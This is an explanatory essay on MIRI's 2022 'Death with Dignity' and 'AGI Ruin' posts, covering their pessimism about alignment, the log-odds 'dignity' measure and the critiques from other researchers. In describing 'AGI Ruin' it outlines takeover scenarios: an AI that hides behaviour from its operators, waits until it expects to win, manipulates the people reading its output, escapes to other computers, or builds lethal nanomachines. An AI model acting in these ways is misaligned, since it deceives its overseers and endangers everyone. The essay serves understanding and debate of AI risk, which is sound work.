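# MIRI's "Death with Dignity" posts of 2022: did they admit a failure of strategy?

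## What was MIRI, and which posts are at issue?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history, its staff focused on how to build an artificial intelligence smarter than people that would not destroy them. In 2022 its leaders wrote that nobody was likely to solve this problem in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, said so most bluntly in a 1 April post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", and gave his reasons in June in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". Some readers saw the posts as an honest reckoning by people who had spent two decades on the problem. Others saw them as fatalism that would discourage everyone still working on it, or as a prophecy that no evidence could refute.

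### The institute and its people

Yudkowsky founded the organization in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. The founders assumed that a greater intelligence would also have better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the question of how to make such a machine safe, which he called "the Friendly AI problem". From about 2006 to 2012 its staff worked mainly on building communities of people who would reason carefully about threats to human survival. Technical research did not become its main work until 2013.

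That research, which MIRI called agent foundations, was mathematics and philosophy more than engineering. Its aim was to define exactly what it would mean for a machine to reason and choose well. Two examples that MIRI singled out in its year-end summary, *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, are Cartesian Frames and infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian Frames, by Scott Garrabrant, is a formal way to describe where an agent stops and its surroundings begin. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how an agent should act when the world is too complicated to describe with a single set of probabilities. In 2017 MIRI also opened a second line of research, heavier on engineering and mostly unpublished. Its leaders gave this up as "largely failed" at the end of 2020, so MIRI was between plans when the 2022 posts appeared. It was not short of money. In the same 2020 summary, MIRI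 described its funding situation as good and announced that it would not hold a fundraiser that winter.

Yudkowsky, a self-taught senior researcher at MIRI, was by far its best-known writer and had never managed its daily operations. He was 42 when the April post appeared and, by his own account, tired and in poor health. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he complained that twenty-one years after entering the field he still had to write such a list himself, although he had tried hard to find a replacement. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists Nate Soares, a former software engineer, as executive director and senior researcher. Soares shared most of Yudkowsky's outlook. Rob Bensinger handled MIRI's research communications. He edited and published much of what the other two wrote or said, and often answered on their behalf when readers asked what they had meant.

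The posts give the views of these leaders, and MIRI's other researchers did not all agree with them. Bensinger's 2021 survey asked, roughly, how likely it was that AI systems doing what nobody intended would ruin most of the value of the future. Five MIRI researchers replied, with answers of 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. All of these are alarmingly high, but the lowest leaves a 34 percent chance of avoiding that outcome and the highest only 2 percent. Five replies are too few to show how the rest of the staff would have answered.

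### Rationalists, funders and laboratories

MIRI's closest ties were to the rationalist community, the people and institutions that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking and LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. MIRI's staff had deliberately helped build this community in the years before 2013. Both of the main 2022 posts appeared on LessWrong. Many of their first readers had learned about the dangers of AI from Yudkowsky, and some had chosen their careers because of his arguments, so his declaration of near-hopelessness mattered more to them than most other people's opinions would have.

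MIRI's money came largely from people close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was among MIRI's biggest donors. By 2022 such funders also paid for a field of AI safety research far larger than MIRI, and many researchers in it thought MIRI's approach was mistaken. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky grudgingly allowed that none of the major effective altruist funders seemed to deny two premises on which his case rests. One is orthogonality, the thesis that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal. The other is instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal gives a mind reason to gather resources and resist being switched off.

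Three companies led the effort to build the technology MIRI feared: DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company; OpenAI; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. MIRI had no authority over them, but some of their researchers read Yudkowsky, argued with him and came to his discussions. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat transcript from September 2021, he expected DeepMind to get to the dangerous technology first and said he might be very interested in working with its researchers if the company set up a closed internal group whose results stayed secret. He saw Anthropic as a "package deal" that he could not join on those terms. He was warier of OpenAI because he thought openness, the ideal in its name, was about the worst strategy available. Still, he believed at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would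 rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was mostly pessimistic about what would happen a year or two later, when less careful groups had caught up.

### Alignment, AGI and P(doom)

Alignment means getting a powerful AI to pursue what its makers intend. This is hard because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Training repeatedly adjusts the system toward outputs that score well and keeps whatever inner tendencies happened to produce them. A common comparison is with evolution, which long favored people who left many descendants, yet produced people who want sex, among other things, rather than descendants above all else. Once they had invented contraception, they kept having sex without having children. An AI that behaved well throughout its training might likewise turn out to want something its makers didn't intend once it had new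 options.

People also use "alignment" for aims ranging from a chatbot that stays polite to a machine that shares human values in every detail. Yudkowsky's sense in *AGI Ruin* is deliberately minimal. He would accept a system that carries out one huge, world-changing engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes. So the reason for his despair was not that nobody could make AI perfectly safe.

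AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A chess engine can beat every grandmaster but cannot file a tax return, while an AGI could learn to do both. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a later, shorter statement of the case, Bensinger describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though evolution never selected for skill at it. He adds that a machine with this ability, at least in science and engineering, would probably outdo people by a wide margin immediately or very soon. MIRI's leaders did not claim to know when AGI would arrive. Soares, in remarks prefacing the September 2021 transcript, put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85 percent and said he would not feel all that shocked if it took two years, or twenty.

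P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will kill humanity or permanently take away its power over its own future. In January 2026, for example, David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress in alignment research, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Such figures are personal judgments, and two people who give the same number may mean different things, since one may be counting only extinction and the other any lasting loss of human control. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote humanity's chance of survival as 0 percent, by which he meant a number too small to bother rounding up.

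### The texts in order

The posts of 2022 grew out of conversations that MIRI had begun to publish the autumn before.

- 11 November 2021: *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* is the lightly edited transcript of the September chat, in which anonymous guests asked Yudkowsky what anyone could still usefully do.
- November 2021 to March 2022: the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations" are transcripts of long debates between Yudkowsky and researchers more hopeful than he was, chiefly Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI to found his own research center, and, in the last of them, Rohin Shah of DeepMind.
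- 1 April 2022: "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" is Yudkowsky's LessWrong post arguing that humanity will almost certainly fail at alignment and that people should work for small improvements in its odds without counting on survival.
- 5 June 2022: Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022) is a list of 43 numbered reasons why AGI would kill everyone on the current course; MIRI put it on its own website five days later.
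- July 2022: "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge" is Soares's review of other researchers' proposals, most of which, he argues, do not touch the central difficulty.
- October 2022: "Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much" is a short argument by Soares that a smaller AI disaster would not bring governments to act sensibly.
- October 2022: "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient" is Soares's case that never building such machines would be a tragedy, and that building them without alignment would be a worse one.
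- December 2022: "Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work" is a post by Bensinger and Soares on why the world should ideally take a break from research that brings AGI closer.

Yudkowsky had used the famous phrase before April, in the September chat. Asked how he would direct other people's research, he first said that he did not know. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and said that preparing for unforeseen luck probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity". Hardly anyone outside the field noticed. The same idea caused an uproar when it appeared under MIRI's name on April Fools' Day, and the date left many readers unsure what to make of it. Daniel Speyer, who quoted the post at length in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the rationalists' winter solstice gathering, said he did not know how seriously to take it.

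The debates with other researchers are a useful check on the posts because they let people who knew the subject respond. MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last in the series, includes Shah's attempt to summarize Yudkowsky's argument with Ngo. Ngo had suggested that people might save themselves with AI systems of limited scope, such as ones that are good at alignment research but don't form long-range plans of their own. Yudkowsky replied that any system able to do such work well enough to matter would already be dangerous. Shah agreed with a good part of Yudkowsky's picture, including that AI systems would come to make far-reaching plans and that this was a major thing to fear. But he gave real weight to the chance that partial safeguards would hold for long enough, or that the systems' goals would turn out tolerable without much effort. He wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had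 spent more time on the claim about limited systems, because he thought much of their disagreement depended on it. Yudkowsky objected to the summary before it was published, and asked people to stop describing things as his "main argument" unless he had called them that himself.

### The moment

All but the last of these texts appeared between OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 and its release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. GPT-3, a program that continues any text it receives, persuaded many specialists that such systems would keep improving as they grew. ChatGPT gave the wider public a conversational version of the same technology. Between the two releases, progress was fast, but few people followed it. In the week after the "Death with Dignity" post, Google announced PaLM, then its largest language model, and OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions.

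In the spring of 2022, few governments had said anything about extinction from AI. Britain's national AI strategy of September 2021 mentioned the long-term risk from unaligned AGI, but a minister who raised the subject in most other countries would have puzzled colleagues. MIRI's leaders were writing for a few thousand people who already knew the vocabulary, and a worldwide halt to AI development seemed to them like fiction. In May 2023 the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking his guests for their P(doom). MIRI's leaders admitted that they had not expected such interest, and it helped turn the institute toward policy.

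To count as an admission of failure, a statement has to be about what MIRI itself did. A gloomy forecast alone doesn't qualify, since someone who had never worked on alignment could have held the same P(doom) as Yudkowsky. Pessimism also wasn't new at MIRI. In 2014, the year before he became director, Soares had already put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5 percent, in the *Financial Times*'s paraphrase. He grew more hopeful for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico, then lost that hope again. MIRI's leaders could concede only that their effort did not succeed, which is compatible with its having been the best thing to try. They could also concede that it was the wrong choice given what they knew at the time, or even that it made matters worse, for example by drawing talent and money toward building AGI. How much of this did they concede in 2022, and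 how much should they have?

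## What does "Death with Dignity" recommend, and how much of it was a joke?

In the April post, Yudkowsky advised people to keep working to prevent a catastrophe even though they expect it to happen. He opened by calling it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard to. He wrote that MIRI had not solved it but at least knew that. He gave Christiano's complicated proposals no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, the huge arrays of numbers that training produces. Yudkowsky expected this research to produce, at best, a highly speculative warning that managers would ignore.

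More responsible companies would not have changed his forecast. He thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. When an anonymous guest in the September 2021 chat asked him whether the outlook was grim mainly for technical or for social reasons, he said the reasons were technical (*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*).

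### A goal for people who expect to lose

Yudkowsky rounded humanity's chance of survival to 0 percent, so doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%". Doubling a very small chance can still matter. If the chance were one in 1,000, raising it to two in 1,000 would save eight million lives on average in a world of eight billion people. But few people can stay motivated for years on a project that they expect to fail 998 times out of 1,000.

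*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a reader's summary of the post, describes three ways to respond to poor odds of survival. The best is to change one's psychology and do the most useful thing however bad the odds, but people rarely manage this. The second is to change one's beliefs and persuade oneself that some plan will probably work. The third, which Yudkowsky proposed, is to change one's goal. He suggested that people stop aiming at survival, which was unlikely, and aim to help humanity "die with dignity", by which he meant improving its odds by whatever amount they could. According to the summary, changing the goal does less damage than changing beliefs, because someone who has talked himself into one hopeful claim will make worse predictions about everything connected with it. A substitute goal can still mislead, though, if the best way to reach it is not the best way to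 survive.

Yudkowsky wrote that a world that tries and fails to read an AI's intentions before it kills everyone dies with more dignity than one in which nobody thought of trying. Such an attempt would be much less likely, he wrote, if Olah had never existed. A world whose companies hear a clear warning and go ahead for reasonable-sounding reasons dies with still more dignity. He also joked about incentives, saying that anyone who earns humanity one dignity point personally dies with a hundred.

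### Preparing for a miracle

Partway through, Yudkowsky revealed what he called the real subtext. His model of AI might be wrong about something fundamental in a way that made the problem easier, but people could take advantage of this only if they had already done a good deal of serious work. He called this kind of error a "miracle", or a "positive model violation". Bensinger explained in the comments that "miracle" meant a pleasant surprise that the model had not predicted, and did not imply a negligible probability.

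In the September chat, Yudkowsky had already connected dignity with preparing for such luck. He also wanted the ability to run fairly large machine learning projects in secret, with staff whom he or someone else had vetted, to be ready in advance. He thought any world that got its miracle would plausibly need this, but nobody seemed to have it and he didn't know how to create it. Bensinger's suggestions in April were easier to act on. He wanted new approaches to alignment, especially ones that would make AI systems easier to understand. He also wanted research groups such as Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, to become excellent at running experiments, so they could move quickly if someone had a breakthrough. And he wanted people to list the more plausible miracles and work out what early evidence for each would look like.

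Preparation could be worthwhile even for a pessimist. Suppose people survive only if a miracle happens and they are ready to use it. With a 1 percent chance of a miracle and a 10 percent chance of being ready, they have a 0.1 percent chance of survival. Raising their chance of being ready to 20 percent doubles their chance of survival, even though the miracle is no more likely. These numbers are invented, and Yudkowsky offered none of his own.

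He warned readers not to get their hopes up, arguing that in a field nobody understands, surprises make life harder more often than easier. When engineers are badly wrong about rocketry, their first rocket usually blows up even sooner than they feared, rather than landing on target with half the expected fuel.

### The arithmetic of a dignity point

Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

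log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

With logarithms in base 2, one unit is a bit, and gaining one bit doubles the odds of survival. The resulting increase in the probability of survival depends on the starting odds.

| Chance of survival | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

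A graph of the chance of survival against the log odds is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky called this the logistic success curve and placed humanity at its flat lower end, where even a great improvement hardly raises the chance of survival. Measured in log odds, the same improvement counts equally everywhere on the curve. He described one bit as a doubling of the *chance* of survival, which is nearly exact close to zero but wrong at higher chances. Doubling a 50 percent chance would make survival certain, which no finite number of bits can do.

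Bits also add up, so ten of them multiply the odds of survival by 1,024, which raises a 0.1 percent chance to about 51 percent. Yudkowsky agreed that enough bits would mean survival, but he expected only a handful of projects to contribute a few bits each, while bad news made the situation look worse.

Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked this unit because it let optimists and pessimists compare their estimates of how much something helps. He imagined a major research success that cut his estimate of the risk from 20 to 10 percent and Yudkowsky's from 99 to 98. In percentage points, the success looks ten times as valuable to Christiano as to Yudkowsky. In log odds, it is worth 1.2 bits to Christiano and 1.0 to Yudkowsky, so they nearly agree about how much it helps, though they still disagree about whether people will live.

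### When more dignity means less survival

When an action's effect is known, maximizing log odds and maximizing the chance of survival favor the same choice, because one rises whenever the other does. They can favor different choices when the action is a gamble. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 percent, and a plan has an even chance of raising it to 10 percent or cutting it to 0.01 percent. With the plan, the chance of survival averages about 5 percent, so anyone who simply wants people to live should accept it.

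Someone collecting dignity points might refuse the plan, even though it multiplies the chance of survival by five. The log odds of survival start at −6.6 bits and move to −3.2 if the plan succeeds or −13.3 if it fails. Success therefore gains about 3.5 bits and failure loses about 6.7, so the plan loses 1.6 bits on average.

The answer depends on the order of the calculation. Averaging the log odds of the two outcomes gives −8.2 bits, which is worse than the starting point. Calculating the overall chance of survival and then taking its log odds gives −4.2 bits, an improvement of 2.4 bits. Only the second method always ranks plans by how likely people are to survive. The first makes people too cautious when survival is unlikely and too reckless when it is likely. In the mirror image of the example, a plan that turns a 99 percent chance of survival into either 99.99 or 90 percent raises the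 average log odds by 1.6 bits, though it lowers the overall chance to about 95 percent.

Averaging would even give people a reason to avoid information. Suppose someone has carried out the first plan but nobody has checked the result. The overall chance is 5 percent, or −4.2 bits. Checking will reveal either −3.2 or −13.3, for an average of −8.2, so it lowers expected dignity by four bits without changing what happens to anyone. That fits badly with Yudkowsky's insistence on facing facts. A reader raised both objections in the comments, using a lottery between a 0.1 and a 1 percent chance of survival.

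Yudkowsky replied that people should aim for the absolute probability of survival in the long run, and that bits were a guide for the short run, while humanity's odds of survival were still very low. He compared this to a gambler who expects many more chances to bet. The gambler should turn down a 51 percent chance of doubling his money if losing would bankrupt him, because he would also lose those later chances.

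The comparison works if further gains are coming. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 percent if nobody does any more work, and later projects will add ten bits. Without the gamble, those bits raise the chance to about 91 percent. With it, the chance ends up at about 99 percent if the gamble succeeds and 9 percent if it fails, an average of 54 percent, so refusing is clearly right. But then the true chance of survival was already 91 percent. The reader who had raised the objection replied similarly that anyone who expects to keep gaining log odds should already have a high estimate. If the chance is 1 percent after counting everything people will do later, the gambler's argument gives no reason to refuse. Dignity points work well as a rough measure of small, steady contributions, but they are a poor guide to large gambles.

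### What dignity rules out

Yudkowsky gave other reasons to reject desperate gambles in the imagined questions and answers that take up most of the post.

Yudkowsky first rejected the idea that dying with dignity means accepting death and no longer fighting. "Don't be ridiculous", he wrote, since giving up would not improve the log odds of humanity's survival. He did allow people to rest. He had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50 percent, where effort changes it most, and had partly burned himself out. He was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

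The second imagined reader has a clever scheme and wants to act as if it will work, reasoning that everyone is dead otherwise. Yudkowsky mainly objected that people who do this stop living in the real world, which is where any miracle would appear. They also seldom stop at one convenient assumption, and assume away each new discouraging fact for the same reason. After three such assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has less than a 1 percent chance of being the real one. *Some* pleasant surprise is much more likely than the particular one a person hopes for, so Yudkowsky wanted people to build skills and resources that would be useful in many cases.

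He also distrusted the estimates behind such schemes. When a plan looked certain to work, even to him, he gave it perhaps a 50 percent chance in practice, and when it seemed to have a 40 percent chance, he put the real figure at 0. So he thought the plan in the earlier example would never offer an even chance of reaching 10 percent, whatever its inventor believed. He gave no cases to support these discounts, though optimism does lead to failures in rocketry and computer security, the fields he compared AI to. A reader who applied a milder discount could find some of the same gambles worth taking.

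He also ruled out public panic. He argued that people who scream in the streets make others associate a true belief with loss of self-control, which would hurt everyone's position if hope appeared. He recommended breaking down in private or with a trusted friend.

Yudkowsky also forbids lying to keep people's spirits up, even to win resources for the cause. He argues that if good people lied, nobody could rely on their word, and they could no longer coordinate with one another. This would be especially harmful after a miracle, when they would have to persuade people they had misled for years to act quickly. The imagined reader keeps looking for an exception, and Yudkowsky eventually tells him never to reason about expected utility again.

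This impatience came from a worry about consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results. Yudkowsky wrote that some people would reject robbing a bank to help the poor because they immediately think of the damage to trust and reputation, the chance of getting caught, and what would happen if others did the same. Others notice only the money reaching the poor, and treat the robbery's other effects as objections to consequentialism rather than as consequences. He thought the second group should rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

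Applying the point to himself, he wrote, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure", so people were relatively safe around him as the end approached. He would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, and he was sure that nothing of the kind would. This is weaker than a promise never to do such things, and Yudkowsky told readers not to take it as a promise to play nice. The argument also depends on hopelessness, so it gives less reason for restraint to a reader who thinks the world can still be saved, although the points about trust and coordination still apply.

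Finally, he defended saying all this in public even though it might drive some people to do something foolish. He argued that he had tried for a while to avoid alarming anyone, which hadn't worked either, and that he had no plans left that other people's panic could disrupt.

### The April Fools question

In the last exchange, an imagined reader points out the date and asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if things really became that desperate. When the reader asks which version to believe, Yudkowsky tells him to work out what is true. He ends by cheerfully sending away anyone who would rather trust the "very serious people" who think AGI is thirty years off. He had said he wanted to give people who might panic an easy way out.

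In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed, Bensinger said that, as far as he knew, only the title and the post's last answer were jokes. The title was funny because "death with dignity" is not really a strategy, and the last answer because it half pretended that the rest was a joke. In the rest of the post, he said, Yudkowsky was honestly stating what he believed in his usual colorful style. Bensinger denied that the post was a preview for some more desperate time. He said the figure of 0 percent was not strictly literal, but attributed that to Yudkowsky's normal way of writing.

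One reader thought the last answer was a lie if Yudkowsky already considered things that desperate. Yudkowsky replied that lies are intended to deceive, and that calling himself a teapot would not be a lie when everybody knew he wasn't one. He added that this was doubly true on April 1. The reader answered that everybody did *not* know, and that someone who says "April Fools" and then makes another plausible claim seems to have stopped joking. The reader had the stronger argument, at least about the word "preview". Bensinger later called that line a mistake because it sounded too plausible. He had complained about the title before publication, though he preferred a post with a bad title to no post.

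Yudkowsky's earlier conversations are good evidence that he meant the rest. Besides the remark in the September chat, he had used "dignity" repeatedly in the MIRI conversations that winter, usually to grade how foolishly people might fail. In the exchange with Christiano published on 22 November 2021, he imagined an early AI that hides behavior its operators would dislike. He expected the operators to praise it for knowing what they think is bad. In a version with "unrealistic amounts of dignity", they recognize the danger and stop, but somebody else goes ahead.

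A week later, in a discussion with Soares and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, he added lower levels to the scale. Developers commonly keep some test cases out of training to see how a system behaves in situations new to it. Yudkowsky said it would be undignified to train an AI on the cases meant to test whether it accepts correction. It would be worse to see bad behavior in the tests and proceed anyway, and worse still never to have thought of such tests. He also proposed a "Law of Even Less Dignified Failure", under which real operators would do something more careless than whatever he had just described. In the last of the conversations, which MIRI published a month before the April post, he offered Shah a choice between an unrealistically dignified account of the end and a realistic one in which everyone died much faster. In April he turned this grim running joke into a goal people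 could work toward.

### What it said about MIRI

Because the title spoke of a new MIRI strategy, readers also wanted to know whether the institute had changed its plans. Bensinger went through five possible meanings and accepted only the first:

- Most of MIRI's research leaders, or at least the largest bloc when weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chance of success very low and would keep making decisions on that basis. (True.)
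- Everyone on the research team put the chance of success below about 5 percent. (False.)
- MIRI would require its researchers to think in terms of "death with dignity". (False.)
- MIRI had given up on reducing the risk from AI. (False, "obviously".)
- MIRI was making pessimism part of its identity and would refuse to become more hopeful if things improved. (False, also "obviously".)

Even the meaning he accepted was hardly new, since Soares had been about as gloomy in 2014. Individual researchers could also choose their own direction without approval from Yudkowsky or Soares. Bensinger guessed that the two men had grown somewhat more pessimistic and less certain which actions would help. They had also come to think that survival was more likely if people in the field talked more candidly. This is a better explanation of why Yudkowsky wrote the post than any change of plan.

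Bensinger rejected the second meaning by relying on his earlier survey, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), in which the five MIRI replies ranged from 66 to 98 percent. He had sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The MIRI figures are answers to the second question, about the chance that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. This outcome is broader than human extinction. One respondent complained that it could cover both the destruction of the world and a wonderful future that might have been far better. Another, who answered 96 percent, was thinking of "instant death".

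So a 70 percent answer does not imply a 30 percent chance of survival, because a respondent might expect people to live on in a future that falls far short of what was possible, or to die from some cause other than misaligned AI. The spread of the answers still counts against the second meaning. The five averaged 80 percent, compared with about 40 percent among all respondents. He had sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, and the other 12 either did not reply or did not say where they worked. The survey was also eleven months old when he cited it, although he doubted that opinions at MIRI had changed much.

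A separate survey from August 2020 gives further reason for caution about the general level of such numbers. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) received replies from 75 of the 135 researchers they approached, including people at MIRI. The average estimate of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23 percent, and the median was 10 percent. Their question was not limited to AI systems going against their deployers' intentions, so they would have expected higher answers than Bensinger's, but the answers were lower. Chance and the different wording may account for some of the gap. Bensinger suggested that some people might also have given him higher answers because they knew that he worked at MIRI and took the risk very seriously.

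## Why did "AGI Ruin" conclude that alignment would not be solved in time?

The April post assumed that humanity would fail. In June, Yudkowsky gave his reasons in "AGI Ruin", which he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He had tried several times to write something more orderly but gave up because readers had different reasons for hope and each wanted theirs answered first. The first 36 of his 43 points are mostly technical, and the rest are mainly about the people working on the problem. Bensinger later wrote in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that the list emphasized open technical problems over the basics.

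"AGI Ruin" argues that people will get no second try at aligning an AI that can kill everyone. An AI too weak to do so cannot stop someone else from building one that can, so people will have to make a powerful AI work. They can train it safely only while it is weak, and must then rely on its good behavior lasting once it is strong. Yudkowsky expected that it would not last, and that nobody would be able to tell in advance.

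### What would count as success

Yudkowsky would have counted any survivors at all as success. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in getting that far, and that anyone who did could probably bring the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. Pointing out that engineers never get perfect safety or mathematical proof therefore doesn't answer his argument. Soares, too, thought it silly to look for provable guarantees.

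Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible, and that ordinary science could find the simple ideas that work if it had a century and unlimited retries. If a textbook with all those ideas arrived from a hundred years in the future, he thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea came from neural networks, in which each unit adds up its inputs and passes the total through a fixed function. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, and the signals that adjust a network during training faded as they passed back through many layers. A later function, ReLU, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. It is much simpler and works much better. Yudkowsky expected the first builders of AGI to have only the equivalent of sigmoids.

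### One try with a lethal system

Yudkowsky saw no reason for AGI to stop at the human level, since DeepMind's AlphaZero had surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also thought a sufficiently capable AI could overpower humanity with little more than an internet connection. In his usual example, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that copy themselves, spread through the air, enter people's blood and kill everyone in the same second. He offered this example as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

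Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of doom at about 5 percent, thought Go was a poor guide because a Go program can score its own games, while many other tasks need people to judge the results, which slows learning. A reader of "AGI Ruin" argued that intelligence alone may give an AI less of an advantage over people than people have over chimpanzees, because humans were once weak hunter-gatherers and grew powerful by accumulating knowledge and working together. Another reader replied that AIs able to copy themselves and read each other's code might cooperate far better than people do.

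If Yudkowsky was right about this power, people face what he called the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone. He thought most of the danger came from the fact that if that AI is misaligned, nobody will survive to correct the mistake. Keeping the AI away from dangerous tools would not be enough, because it might break into other computers and build a successor smarter than itself, or manipulate the people who read its output. Time is also limited, because more groups become able to build AGI as chips and methods improve, and Yudkowsky thought the world could not simply decide not to build it.

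Christiano answered the list later that June in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", and agreed with about half of it, according to *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. He accepted that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought Yudkowsky often slid into the much stronger claim that people could learn nothing useful from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal from weaker systems. He was more worried that nothing would force companies to do so. An airplane that won't fly is useless until its makers find out why, but a company can sell a profitable AI without solving alignment.

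Yudkowsky accepted in his third point that people can gather "all sorts of information" from AIs too weak to kill them, but he and Christiano disagreed about how much of it would still hold for a stronger one. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published in August 2022, contains anonymous comments by eight members of the team on most of Yudkowsky's points. Two mostly agreed with the third point but called it misleading, and cited Christiano's objection. Another observed that if "dangerous" means that failure implies extinction, the point is a truism. It is a reason for despair only if what people learn from safe systems no longer holds when they need it for dangerous ones.

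A reader of Pope's criticisms argued that an AI that wanted to take over would also have to succeed on its first attempt, because a failed attack might frighten governments into stopping AI development. That would help if the AI were reckless, but Yudkowsky pictured one that waits and grows more capable until it fully expects to win.

### Why a harmless AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky argued that developers could not avoid the danger by building only weak AI to postpone the critical try. He compared this to building a sponge, which is very safe but does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concluded that somebody would have to use an early AGI for a *pivotal act*, one large action that stops anyone else from building a lethal one. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He did not recommend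 this, but used it as a mild overestimate of the power required because respectable people would refuse to discuss the pivotal acts he knew of.

Yudkowsky also denied that any "weak" pivotal act exists. If a passively safe AI could perform the act, he saw no reason why people could not do it already. If people could not, the AI would have to come up with things they couldn't, which takes dangerous ability. He also argued that builders cannot give an AI only one useful skill. Any method that can drive red cars can drive blue ones, and an AI able to find every GPU could build many other things with the same technology. He compared such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the features that keep it safe.

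Much of the pessimism depends on this step, because it determines how powerful the first useful AI has to be. Christiano thought it was a mistake to look for a single decisive act. He argued that aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research, give governments convincing demonstrations of the danger, and take up the easy opportunities for profit and influence that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow quickly. None of these has to save the world by itself, and an AI might be able to help with each of them before it was powerful enough to defeat humanity.

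The claim that a pivotal act is necessary was also among the four that drew the most disagreement from the DeepMind respondents. They agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but rejected the assumption that a few people would do it with a single action. One thought a strategy that people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. Another expected most of the world to oppose a "tremendously ambitious" AGI and to be content with many systems that were more limited. This respondent thought AI would be better used to explain the risks and help people write better regulations.

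Yudkowsky thought such proposals sounded sensible mainly because they were respectable. He imagined someone using GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, to improve public debate on Twitter with scientifically literate arguments. He wrote that this would be cool, but that Facebook would still destroy the world six months later. His reply is convincing only if nobody can stop Facebook by ordinary means. If governments can, an AI that helps them reach and enforce an agreement would be enough, even if it could not destroy GPUs.

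### Safe training for a dangerous job

If people do need a powerful AI, they have to train it where failure is harmless and then rely on it to behave well where failure is fatal, because they can't penalize it for an attempt that kills them. But systems often behave unpredictably outside their training distribution, the range of situations they meet in training.

"AGI Ruin" also argues that an AI could not learn such a task by trial and error. Developers can let a program lose a million games of Go, but a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive, and people would notice repeated attempts to destroy the world's GPUs and stop them well before the thousandth. The AI would therefore have to do something enormous that it had never practiced, and its alignment would have to carry over to that task too.

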